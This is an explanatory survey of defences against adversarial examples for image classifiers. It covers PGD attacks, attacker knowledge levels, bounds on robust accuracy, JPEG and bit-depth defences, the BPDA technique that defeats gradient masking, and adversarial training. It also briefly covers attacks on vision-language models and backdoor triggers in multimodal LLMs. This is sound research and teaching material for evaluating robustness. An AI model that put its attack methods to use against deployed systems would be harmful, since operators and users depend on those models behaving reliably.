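# Where defences against adversarial examples act: on the input, in training, or across several prediction steps

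## Evasion attacks and the three places a defence can act

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In the textbook case, the attacker makes every pixel of a photograph very slightly brighter or darker, and the classifier returns "ship" for what people still see as a horse. Evasion leaves the model unchanged, unlike poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the parameters before the model goes into use.

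Evasion attacks are older than modern neural networks. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters by editing the messages. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to find adversarial examples, according to the history in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

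A spammer may rewrite a whole message, whereas attacks in the newer literature may make only small changes. This restriction makes scoring easier. If the change is small enough, the correct answer stays the same, so a researcher can mark the model's answer against the old label without asking a person to check the input again. The restriction has little to do with security, as *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) points out, because a machine cannot distinguish a large change from a small one and either does the same damage.

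A defender can act in three places. They can inspect or clean the input before the model receives it. They can train the model to withstand small changes to the input. Or they can change the prediction procedure, for example by using random numbers, running several steps or taking a vote among several models. The choice affects how much an attacker has to find out and how a researcher must test the defence.

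### The attacker's problem

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem in this form and showed that most earlier attacks were attempts, of varying quality, to solve it. The set $S$ contains the permitted changes. The subscript $\infty$ means that the limit applies to the largest change in any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A common budget is 8/255, or eight brightness steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The size of a change can also be measured with the $\ell_2$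 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the two images, or with $\ell_0$, which counts how many pixel values differ.

A linear classifier shows why small changes to an input can have a large effect. Suppose the input is a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and answers "horse" if the total, or score, is positive. Suppose also that every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 8/255 from each number with a positive weight and adds 8/255 to each number with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, so all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 0.96. Any picture of a horse that originally scored less than that is now misclassified.

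Changing a single value from black to full brightness moves the score by only 0.01. If each value moved by 8/255 in a random direction, the shifts would mostly cancel, and the typical total would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the attacker's. A model can therefore be stable under random noise but still vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the sign of each change. The size of the possible shift also depends on how distance is measured. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, another common choice for pictures of this size, the same attacker could shift the score by only about 0.28.

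### Projected gradient descent

For the linear classifier one calculation gives the best attack, because the gradient (the list of directions in which the score rises fastest) is the same at every point. The one-step attack known as the fast gradient sign method treats a neural network as if it too were linear: it moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that the gradient indicates. In a real network the gradient changes along the way, so a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short ones:

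1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has left the permitted range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then start again from another random point and keep any image that fools the model.

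In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

If a pixel value is 100 and the budget is 8, the attack can change it to anything from 92 to 108. The random start might put it at 105. With steps of 2, the attack moves it to 107 and then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. The attack adjusts the other 3,071 values separately during the same steps.

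This climb may not end at the highest point, because the loss of a neural network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much that matters by restarting PGD 100,000 times around each of several test images. The peaks were far apart, in directions nearly at right angles to one another, but almost equal in height. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They did not rule out isolated higher peaks, and their evidence came from networks whose gradients were informative. A defence that rounds pixel values before classification has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so step 2 returns nothing useful, though the adversarial examples may all still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. Attackers get around it by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when they compute gradients, a technique called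 BPDA.

### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the model's parameters, which not every attacker has. A white-box attacker knows the whole defended system, a grey-box attacker knows the model but not the defence around it, and a black-box attacker sees only outputs. Black-box attackers can still estimate gradients from the confidence scores that a service returns, or search along the boundary between two answers if it returns only a label. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Black-box attackers can also train a substitute model, attack it with PGD, and send the result to the real target, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

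A network's accuracy under attack can depend heavily on how much the attacker knows about it. In 2017, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and 64% when the adversarial examples were made using a different network.

Which figure matters depends on the purpose. Real attackers often use cruder methods than any of these. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the system had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. But a defence that works only while nobody studies it may fail once somebody does, so researchers prefer the white-box attacker as a worst case. *Adversarial Examples on Object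 Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) catalogues 28 attacks, only a handful of which work without access to the model.

Sources define these labels differently, so two papers can both report "white-box robustness" and mean different things. NIST includes knowledge of the defence in white-box knowledge, so it counts adaptive attacks (those designed against a particular defence) as white-box. It counts an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters as one kind of grey-box attacker. Serban and colleagues treat grey-box as a special case of black-box. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, use "white-box" for an attacker who has full access to the model but is unaware of the defence, which is the grey-box attacker as defined above.

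This ambiguity does not matter for a defence contained entirely in the model's parameters, because anyone who has the parameters also has the defence, so grey-box and white-box knowledge are the same. They differ when the defender adds a separate step in front of the model. An attacker who doesn't know about that step can then have an exact copy of the network and still compute gradients for the wrong system. Serban and colleagues argue more generally that most proposed defences give a false sense of security because they assume that the attacker does not know about them.

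### Two bounds on robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model answers correctly, which anyone can measure with a labelled test set. Robust accuracy is the share that the model answers correctly under every permitted change, and there are too many changes to try them all. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark and ranking of robust image classifiers, that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard for the usual distance limits even when the network has a single layer.

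Researchers bound robust accuracy from above and below. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and PGD finds adversarial examples for 350 of those 900. Robust accuracy is then at most 55%, and it could be lower, because a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining 550 images. If a verification method proves that no permitted change alters the answer for 400 of those 550, robust accuracy is at least 40%. The other 150 images remain undecided.

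An attack gives an upper bound on robustness, and a proof gives a lower bound. This also holds for a single image when robustness is measured as a distance. If an attack succeeds with a change of 5/255, the safe radius is less than 5/255, and if a proof covers changes up to 2/255, the safe radius is at least 2/255.

A lower bound on robust accuracy is often far too low, especially when the trainer did not prepare the network for verification, which is why Croce and colleagues rank models by upper bounds alone. An upper bound is too high when the attack is weakened by a badly chosen step size, too few steps or a masked gradient. A reported robust accuracy of 70% therefore depends on the quality of the attack, and further attacks can only lower it. One model on the 2021 *RobustBench* list had 66.58% under the standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, and 66.56% after its makers added another attack.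 Such a small gap suggests that both results are close to the true value, though two attacks that miss the same adversarial examples would also agree.

### One image through the pipeline

When somebody uploads a photograph of the horse to a classification service, the photograph's owner may already have altered it. In what Wang and colleagues call a preemptive defence, the owner makes a small protective change before release that moves the image away from the boundaries between classes. The attacker then adds $\delta$, and the resulting image reaches the service.

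The service may first run the image through a detector, which accepts or rejects it. The detector is often a second classifier trained to tell altered images from natural ones. Detectors make accuracy harder to measure, because someone must decide whether a rejection counts as a correct answer. Rejecting natural images also lowers clean accuracy. Detectors have done badly against informed attackers, too. Carlini and Wagner, whose work NIST summarises, got past ten of them.

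The next stage is preprocessing, in which a function $T$ changes the image so that the model $f$ receives $T(x+\delta)$ instead of $x+\delta$. $T$ may be fixed, like JPEG compression or a reduction in the number of colours, or random, like a crop at an arbitrary position. It may also be purification, in which a generative model rebuilds the image in the hope of removing the attacker's change. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguish a variety that takes more computation. For each incoming image, the defender solves an optimisation problem at prediction time, much as the attacker did, to find a correction $\gamma$, and then classifies $x+\delta+\gamma$.

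The image now enters the model. If the defender used adversarial training, then before the upload the trainer repeatedly looked for the perturbations that maximise the model's loss and adjusted the parameters to keep that loss low. Making a prediction with this model takes no more compute than with an undefended model of the same size. Defences based on the choice of architecture also act at this stage.

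A defence can combine several predictions instead of relying on a single pass through one model. Randomised smoothing runs the same model on many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote. Other defences average the predictions of models trained in different ways. The service can also withhold its confidence scores, distort them slightly to make a black-box attacker's estimates less accurate, or block an account that sends a long run of nearly identical images. These three measures hinder only attackers who depend on queries.

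A white-box attacker treats the full route from upload to answer as one function, $F$, and tries to maximise the loss of $F(x+\delta)$, which is a different problem from attacking $f$ alone. If $F$ draws random numbers, the loss of a given input varies from run to run, so the attacker maximises the average loss over many draws. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

The pipeline also determines the order in which the attacker and defender act. A defender who trains a model acts first, and the attacker can then study the model. A defender who purifies images acts after the attacker submits one, but if the cleaning procedure is fixed, an attacker with a copy can test images against it beforehand. Acting last therefore helps the defender only if the procedure includes something the attacker could not test against in advance, such as a secret or a fresh random draw. Even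 a random draw protects less if the attacker can resubmit the same image until the attack succeeds.

The preemptive defence of Wang and colleagues is at the far end of this order, because the defender acts before the attacker has seen the image. Their adaptive attack exploits this by applying the protection a second time. It takes the difference between the twice-protected and once-protected images as an estimate of the original protective change, then subtracts that estimate. An attacker with full access to the defender's settings can partly undo the protection this way. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the defence kept a margin of 2.2 percentage points over no defence.

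### The single-model, single-phase setting

Much of the research on robustness considers only one trained model making one deterministic forward pass, with no separate step before or after it. This is the single-model, single-phase setting. It includes an adversarially trained network, but not the same network behind a JPEG compressor or a vote over predictions on a hundred noisy copies of the input.

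The definitions given so far apply here because the same input always produces the same answer, so a model either classifies an image correctly under every permitted change or does not. If the answer depends on a random draw, a model may classify an altered image of a horse correctly nine times in ten, and robust accuracy needs a new definition before anyone can measure it.

Croce and colleagues rank only classifiers that have usable gradients, a fully deterministic forward pass and no optimisation loop at prediction time. These rules are slightly broader than the single-phase setting. As worded, they would allow a classifier that averages the outputs of three deterministic networks, or one that applies a smooth, fixed blur to the input of a single network.

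### How surveys sort defences

Published surveys agree that it is sensible to classify defences by where they act in the pipeline, but they differ on what those places are.

Serban and colleagues divide defences into two groups. Guards detect or transform inputs and leave the model unchanged. Defences by design are built into the model and comprise adversarial training, special architectures, and certified defences, which come with a proof. Serban and colleagues also grade each defence for strength, and all 19 guards receive the lowest grade. Adversarial training as Mądry's group practised it receives the highest, as do five of the seven certified methods. The grades date from 2020, so they don't cover later guards, notably those built on diffusion models.

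Wu and colleagues divide the life of a system into five stages: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. The scheme is meant to cover several kinds of attack, and two of its stages do not concern evasion. Post-training defences counter backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker planted through the training data, and deployment defences counter tampering with the stored parameters. The remaining options against adversarial examples are architecture, adversarial training and defences at inference. Wu and colleagues write that the defender controls only the input samples at inference, a description that does not clearly cover a vote among several models.

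Wang and colleagues distinguish defences that act when the content is created, during training and at test time. Theirs is the only one of these schemes that includes defences applied before the attacker acts, and they propose such a defence themselves. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, divide defences into pre-, in- and post-training stages. NIST lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three kinds of defence that it considers to have held up.

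Purification and randomised smoothing show where the schemes part ways.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Purification | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serban and colleagues | Outside or inside the model | Guard; one purifier, PixelDefend, is listed as a detector | Absent from the catalogue |
| Wu and colleagues | Stage of the life cycle | Inference | A version with a denoiser, at inference |
| Wang and colleagues | Moment of the defender's action | Test time | Neither training nor test-time definition describes a vote |
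| Duddu and colleagues | Stage relative to training | Post-training | In-training |
| NIST | What has held up | A diffusion denoiser appears as a part of smoothing | A class of its own |

Purification is less troublesome to classify, since everyone who sorts defences by time places it after training, but one generative model can serve several purposes. PixelDefend estimates how probable an image is among natural images. A defender can use that estimate to reject improbable inputs, which is detection, or to nudge them towards probable ones, which is purification, and Wu and colleagues list it under both. Similarly, a diffusion model that removes noise from an image is a purifier when used alone in front of a classifier, but it can also be part of a provably robust defence that adds known noise to the image many times and counts the classifier's predictions as votes.

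Randomised smoothing is harder to classify. Like a guard, it can wrap an existing classifier without altering it. But it also provides a guarantee, so Serban and colleagues would count it as a certified defence and therefore a defence by design. It works poorly unless the classifier can handle noisy images, which defenders often train it to do. Duddu and colleagues classify it as an in-training defence but state that it "modifies the training and inference".

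Other papers avoid the difficulty by using a different criterion. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) first separates provable from empirical defences, then divides the empirical ones into robust training, detection and purification. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026) divides defences into preventive ones, reactive ones that operate at inference, and a certifiable category for smoothing. The first two categories describe when a defence acts, but the third describes what its makers can prove, so smoothing fits both the second and the third. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) sorts defences by mechanism into multiple models, fixed transformations, random transformations and detection. It leaves out adversarial training because a defender can combine it with almost any of these, and it acknowledges that the categories are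 not absolute.

Duddu and colleagues tested how well the stage at which defences act predicts whether they work together. They examined pairs of defences against different risks, such as evasion, poisoning and leaks of private data. Under a simple rule from earlier work, two defences are compatible if and only if they act at different stages. On eight combinations with known results, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 40%, where guessing would give 50%. Their own method, which also considers what each defence changes and whether a later one undoes it, reached 90%. On 30 new combinations, the rule reached 36% and their method 86%.

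## Fixed input transformations: compression and reduced colour depth

Defending a classifier takes the least effort when the defence acts on the input. A fixed transformation, such as JPEG compression or a reduction in the number of colours, slightly changes each image before classification, so the classifier never receives the exact pixels that the attacker chose. The defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier, or even own it. This suits applications that use a large pretrained vision model unmodified. *Dithering Defense* (2026), which proposes rounding colours and spreading the rounding error over neighbouring pixels, argues that adversarial training requires too much computation for such models and does not fit the practice of leaving their parameters frozen.

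### Why researchers expected small changes to disappear

An adversarial change is small and precisely arranged, so an operation that discards fine detail might destroy it. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues tried several such operations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. Guo and colleagues kept 3 of the usual 8 bits, which leaves eight levels per colour. JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of patterns, from even shading to fine texture, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds fine textures most coarsely, so faint ones often round to zero. Guo and colleagues also used total variation minimisation, a smoothing method that drops a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the simplest picture consistent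 with the rest.

The attacker in these tests was grey-box and did not know about the transformation. With smoothing, the network classified 30–40% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 76% without an attack. Retraining the network on transformed images helped a great deal, but avoiding retraining is one of the main attractions of the approach. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction were weak against an attacker who had a copy of the retrained network, even one who did not know about the transformation.

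Guo and colleagues concluded that a good transformation should be random and have no usable gradient. They criticised adversarial training because the network it produces is differentiable and therefore open to gradient attacks.

### One pixel value, rounded to eight levels

With 3 bits, the available levels are 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255. Each pixel value rounds to the nearest level, so values from 55 to 91 become 73, and values from 92 to 127 become 109.

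If a pixel has a value of 110 and the attacker's budget is 8, the attacker can choose any value from 102 to 118. All of these round to 109, so the defence removes the change completely. A pixel with a value of 95 also rounds to 109, but the attacker can lower it to 91, which rounds to 73, so the defence turns a change of 4 into a change of 36.

Rounding cancels most of the individual changes, because only 112 of the 256 possible values lie close enough to a boundary for the attacker to push them across, half upwards and half downwards. In the linear classifier from the previous section, with its 3,072 values and weights of 0.01 or −0.01, the attacker needs each value to move in one particular direction. If the values are spread evenly, about 672 of them can cross a boundary in that direction. Each crossing moves the score by one seventh of 0.01, for a total of 0.96. The attacker achieved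 the same total without rounding, because for this classifier the enlarged changes make up for the cancelled ones.

Finer rounding removes even fewer individual changes. With 5 bits, the levels are about 8 steps apart, so a change of 8 nearly always moves a pixel value to a different level. With 6 or 7 bits, it always does.

JPEG has a similar limit. If an attacker brightens a whole block by 8 steps, the number that stores the block's average brightness rises by 64. At quality 75, the standard JPEG tables round that number to multiples of 8, so the change survives intact. Compression removes faint texture, but the attacker can use patterns that it preserves.

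Because a deep network is not linear, a change computed for the unrounded image may lose much of its effect after rounding. The bigger obstacle for the attacker is that rounding removes the useful gradient. The rounded value is a step function of the original pixel value. Its slope is zero on each step, since 94, 95 and 96 all become 109, and undefined at the edges. This is the gradient masking described in the previous section, and it leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

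### How BPDA gets past the staircase

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for this situation. Write $g$ for the rounding and $f$ for the network's loss. The chain rule gives the slope of $f(g(x))$ as the slope of $f$ at $g(x)$, multiplied by the slope of $g$, which is zero. Because $g(x)$ is close to $x$, BPDA treats the slope of $g$ as 1:

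$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

For the pixel value of 95, suppose that the loss rises as the pixel gets darker, and that PGD uses steps of 2:

1. Run the real defence forwards. The value 95 becomes 109, and the network computes its loss from 109.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at 109. It is negative, so a lower value would raise the loss.
3. Pass that gradient back to the original pixel as if the rounding had not happened.
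4. Lower the original value from 95 to 93. It still rounds to 109, so the loss has not changed and the gradient points the same way.
5. Lower it again, to 91. It now rounds to 73, and the network receives a much darker pixel.

The approximation was wrong about step 4, where the move had no effect, but right about the general direction, because a large enough increase in a pixel's value does raise its rounded value. In a real attack all the pixels move together, some of them cross a boundary in each round, and the errors tend to average out over many rounds. BPDA therefore often needs more iterations than ordinary PGD. It also needs the real rounding in step 1. Athalye and colleagues found that attacks which used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes worked far less well or failed, because they optimised the image against the approximation instead of the real system.

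The stand-in does not have to be the identity. Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues wanted to stop the network from behaving like the linear classifier above, where many tiny changes add up. To attack this defence, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp during the backward pass. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of about 8/255, whereas Buckman and colleagues had measured 50% with their own attack.

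They had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80%. The new attack reduced that to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the training, which had used the weaker attack and so did not prepare the network for the new one.

### Seven of nine defences

Athalye and colleagues examined thermometer encoding and eight other defences from papers accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

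| Defence | Data | Obstacle to gradients | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Missing or wrong gradients | 0% |
| Input transformations of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | Missing gradients, randomness | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | CIFAR-10 | Missing or wrong gradients | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Randomness | 0% |
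| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Very long computation | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Very long computation | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15%, at half the budget |

The figures come from different datasets and attack budgets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But the two defences whose claims held up both act during training, and neither masks its gradients.

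BPDA with the identity was enough to defeat JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. Attacking the randomised transformations also required averaging over many random draws. Guo and colleagues had reported accuracy above 60% for their best defences. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure, then reduced it to 0% at the smallest budget in the original paper. The earlier measurement was sound, but it used attacks that did not try to get through the transformation.

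Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of masked gradients. One is that one-step attacks beat iterative ones, or black-box attacks beat white-box ones, although the stronger attacker should never do worse. Gradients may also be masked if random search finds adversarial examples that gradient descent missed, if allowing larger perturbations doesn't make attacks more successful, or if some images are still classified correctly when perturbations are unlimited. The thermometer encoding paper had reported a black-box attack that beat a white-box one. Adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

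### Twelve settings, two attackers

The same pattern appears in recent tests. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which a small model on a device answers when it is confident and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. The attacker tries to lower the small model's confidence so that far more images go to the cloud than should. On 1,000 images, the device sent 46.3% to the cloud without an attack and 99.9% under a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

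They then tested 12 preprocessing settings in front of the small model: JPEG at three qualities, bit-depth reduction to 7, 6 and 5 bits, three strengths of random noise, a median filter, random resizing with padding, and a combination of rounding and median filtering. Against an attacker who ignored the preprocessing, JPEG at quality 50 did best, but the device still sent 85.6% of the images to the cloud. Against an attacker who optimised through the preprocessing, using BPDA or averaging over random draws, the share was at least 99.8% in every setting.

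When there was no attack, the preprocessing reduced the small model's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share of images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points, depending on the setting.

The experiment measures lost confidence rather than wrong labels. It gave the attacker a budget of 8/255, although 0.5/255 was enough to send nearly every image to the cloud without preprocessing. A transformation could therefore have removed most of the attack's effect and still failed the test. The result shows that none of the 12 settings stops an attacker with such a large budget, but it doesn't show how much each would help at a smaller one.

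*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for an attack with a different goal, in which the attacker uses PGD to make images that trigger a backdoor planted earlier. Rounding to 6 bits left the attack's success rate at 98.9%, 5 bits reduced it to 82.0%, and 4 bits reduced it to zero. When the attacker treated the slope of the rounding as 1, the rate was about 99% at all three depths.

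### Compression that invents plausible detail

A few newer compressors based on neural networks have withstood attacks for longer. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, attribute this to what they call realism, meaning that the reconstructed images resemble natural photographs as a group, even where they differ from the particular original. A realistic compressor may replace the exact texture of a tree's leaves with another that looks right. The researchers argue that this helps because the classifier receives an image of the kind it was trained on, without the blocks and blurs of ordinary compression, and because the invented detail covers what remains of the attacker's change.

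One compressor, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, so Räber and colleagues could compare high and low realism in the same network. They attacked it with PGD using its true gradients, mostly with 10 steps. This is a weak attack by the standards of Athalye and colleagues, who used between 100 and 10,000 steps. Räber and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 5,000 images with 400 steps. The table gives the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier on the compressor's output.

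| | No attack | 4/255, 10 steps | 4/255, 400 steps | 8/255, 10 steps | 8/255, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRDR, high realism | 62.0% | 36.1% | 19.2% | 24.4% | 6.5% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.1% | 16.2% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| JPEG | 71.0% | – | 0.3% | – | 0.02% |

Most of the apparent robustness at 8/255 therefore reflected how much computation the attack needed. Accuracy was still falling between 200 and 400 steps, from 7.5% to 6.5%, so the true figure is probably lower still. Athalye and colleagues had warned against treating a defence as more robust just because it takes longer to attack, even ten times longer.

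Realism seems to help, at least at the smaller budget. The high-realism setting stayed ahead at every number of steps. Its better accuracy on unaltered images explains only part of this lead. At 4/255 and 400 steps, it kept 31% of its clean accuracy, against 17% for low realism. Räber and colleagues argue that masked gradients do not explain the difference, because the loss around an image was about equally jagged in both settings. But it was about six times as jagged as without the compressor, and they acknowledge that some masking remains. In some tests, attacks on the high-realism compressor worked better with gradients from a less realistic setting than with its own.

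Two of their other results show how misleading such numbers can be. A learned compressor called Hyperprior kept 79% accuracy after 400 steps at 8/255. Replacing its gradients with random numbers made almost no difference, so they had been giving the attack no information. When Räber and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the compressor and used that network's gradients in BPDA, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

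The other result corrected their earlier work, which had reported that repeated compression strengthens the defence. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy was 68% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7% when the attacker computed them through a single round.

Realistic compression also did not make already robust models more robust. Räber and colleagues used CRDR to compress the inputs to 11 leading models from *RobustBench*, and accuracy fell for every model, with and without an attack.

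### In front of somebody else's model

JPEG takes almost no time, and even CRDR needs only about 1.5 seconds for 100 images, although this makes the whole prediction take four times as long. Rebuilding 100 images with a diffusion model can take more than an hour. A fixed transformation also works when the defender can't see inside the model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports tests on eight models that answer questions about images, including the older commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. JPEG reduced the attack's average success rate from 43% to 29%, and its success rate on GPT-4o from 16.6% to 8.4%. Bit-depth reduction barely helped, lowering the average only to 42%.

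Those figures apply to an attacker who has not prepared for compression, and preparing for it is not hard. Some of the attack images in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, were optimised to survive JPEG compression at quality settings as low as 10.

All of this assumes that the image is compressed after the attack. But many platforms compress pictures on upload, and an attacker may get hold of the file later. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) tested that order in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. On CIFAR-100, a one-step attack on original images left a standard network with 23.4% accuracy. The same attack on compressed images left it with 8.5%, although the visible distortion was similar. They attribute the difference to the detail lost in compression, which leaves the image closer to the boundary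 with another class, so the attacker can cross it with a smaller change.

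## Adversarial training: one model and one forward pass

The two defences that held up in the tests by Athalye and colleagues both use adversarial training. The trainer attacks the classifier throughout training and adjusts its parameters so that the attacks succeed less often. The finished model answers with one ordinary forward pass, so an attacker needs no workaround such as BPDA.

### The objective and one training step

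Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from the first section, and the minimum outside is the trainer's. If the inner maximum is small for some image, no permitted change can fool the model on that image, including changes that nobody has tried. The trainer cannot compute this maximum exactly, so PGD supplies an estimate. One update with $k$ attack steps goes like this:

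```
take a batch of images x with labels y
δ ← random values between −ε and ε
repeat k times:
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the pixels
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
    limit every value of δ to the range −ε to ε
h ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the parameters θ
θ ← θ − η · h
```

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the parameters move. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 attack steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. They used only one random start per image in each update, because each image gets a new one when it comes up again later in training.

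The last two lines treat $\delta$ as fixed, although the worst change depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and $\delta$ truly maximises the loss. Neither condition holds here, since a neural network's loss has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In the experiments, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

Robust classification also needs a larger network. A robust classifier has to put each training image, along with a whole cube of altered images around it, on the correct side of a boundary, which takes a more complicated boundary than ordinary classification does. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

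Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version kept 56.1% accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. The RobustBench leaderboard now lists it at 44.04%, because stronger attacks have lowered the upper bound on its robust accuracy.

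### Why training against a single step can fail

Training with $k=1$ would take much less computation. But when Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step method at a large perturbation budget, it was not robust to PGD and also did poorly on unaltered images.

The one-step attack tests each image at only one point, the corner of the permitted region to which the gradient leads. Training can lower the loss at that corner, or bend the loss surface so that the gradient leads to a harmless corner. Either way, the training loss falls while the rest of the region still contains adversarial examples, a failure called gradient masking. The network can also learn to recognise the perturbations, which reveal information about the correct label because the attack used that label to compute them. This is called label leaking.

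PGD with random starts reaches many different points, which are harder to guard individually. The problem is milder at small perturbation budgets, because the loss is close to linear and a single step lands near the point PGD would find. Training with less compute can also give some robustness at 8/255. RobustBench lists four models from projects on fast adversarial training, with robust accuracies between 41.47% and 44.83%, about the same as the 2017 network.

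### TRADES: a separate price for robustness

PGD training uses only attacked images, so the trainer has no direct way to give up some robustness for accuracy on ordinary ones. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the model misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a change within the budget to push them across.

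A small example shows how accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between "positive" and "negative" at intervals of $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but an attacker can push every input into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no change to the input affects its answer, so its robust error is only 50%. The example doesn't prove that image classifiers must have this trade-off, because a photograph of a horse is never within 8/255 of a photograph of a ship.

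The training method of Zhang and colleagues, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

The cross-entropy CE is the usual training loss, computed on the unaltered image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much the model's class probabilities change under attack. During training, the attack searches for the image change that alters these probabilities most, regardless of the correct label. Setting $\beta=0$ gives ordinary training, while a very large $\beta$ favours a model that gives nearly the same output for every image.

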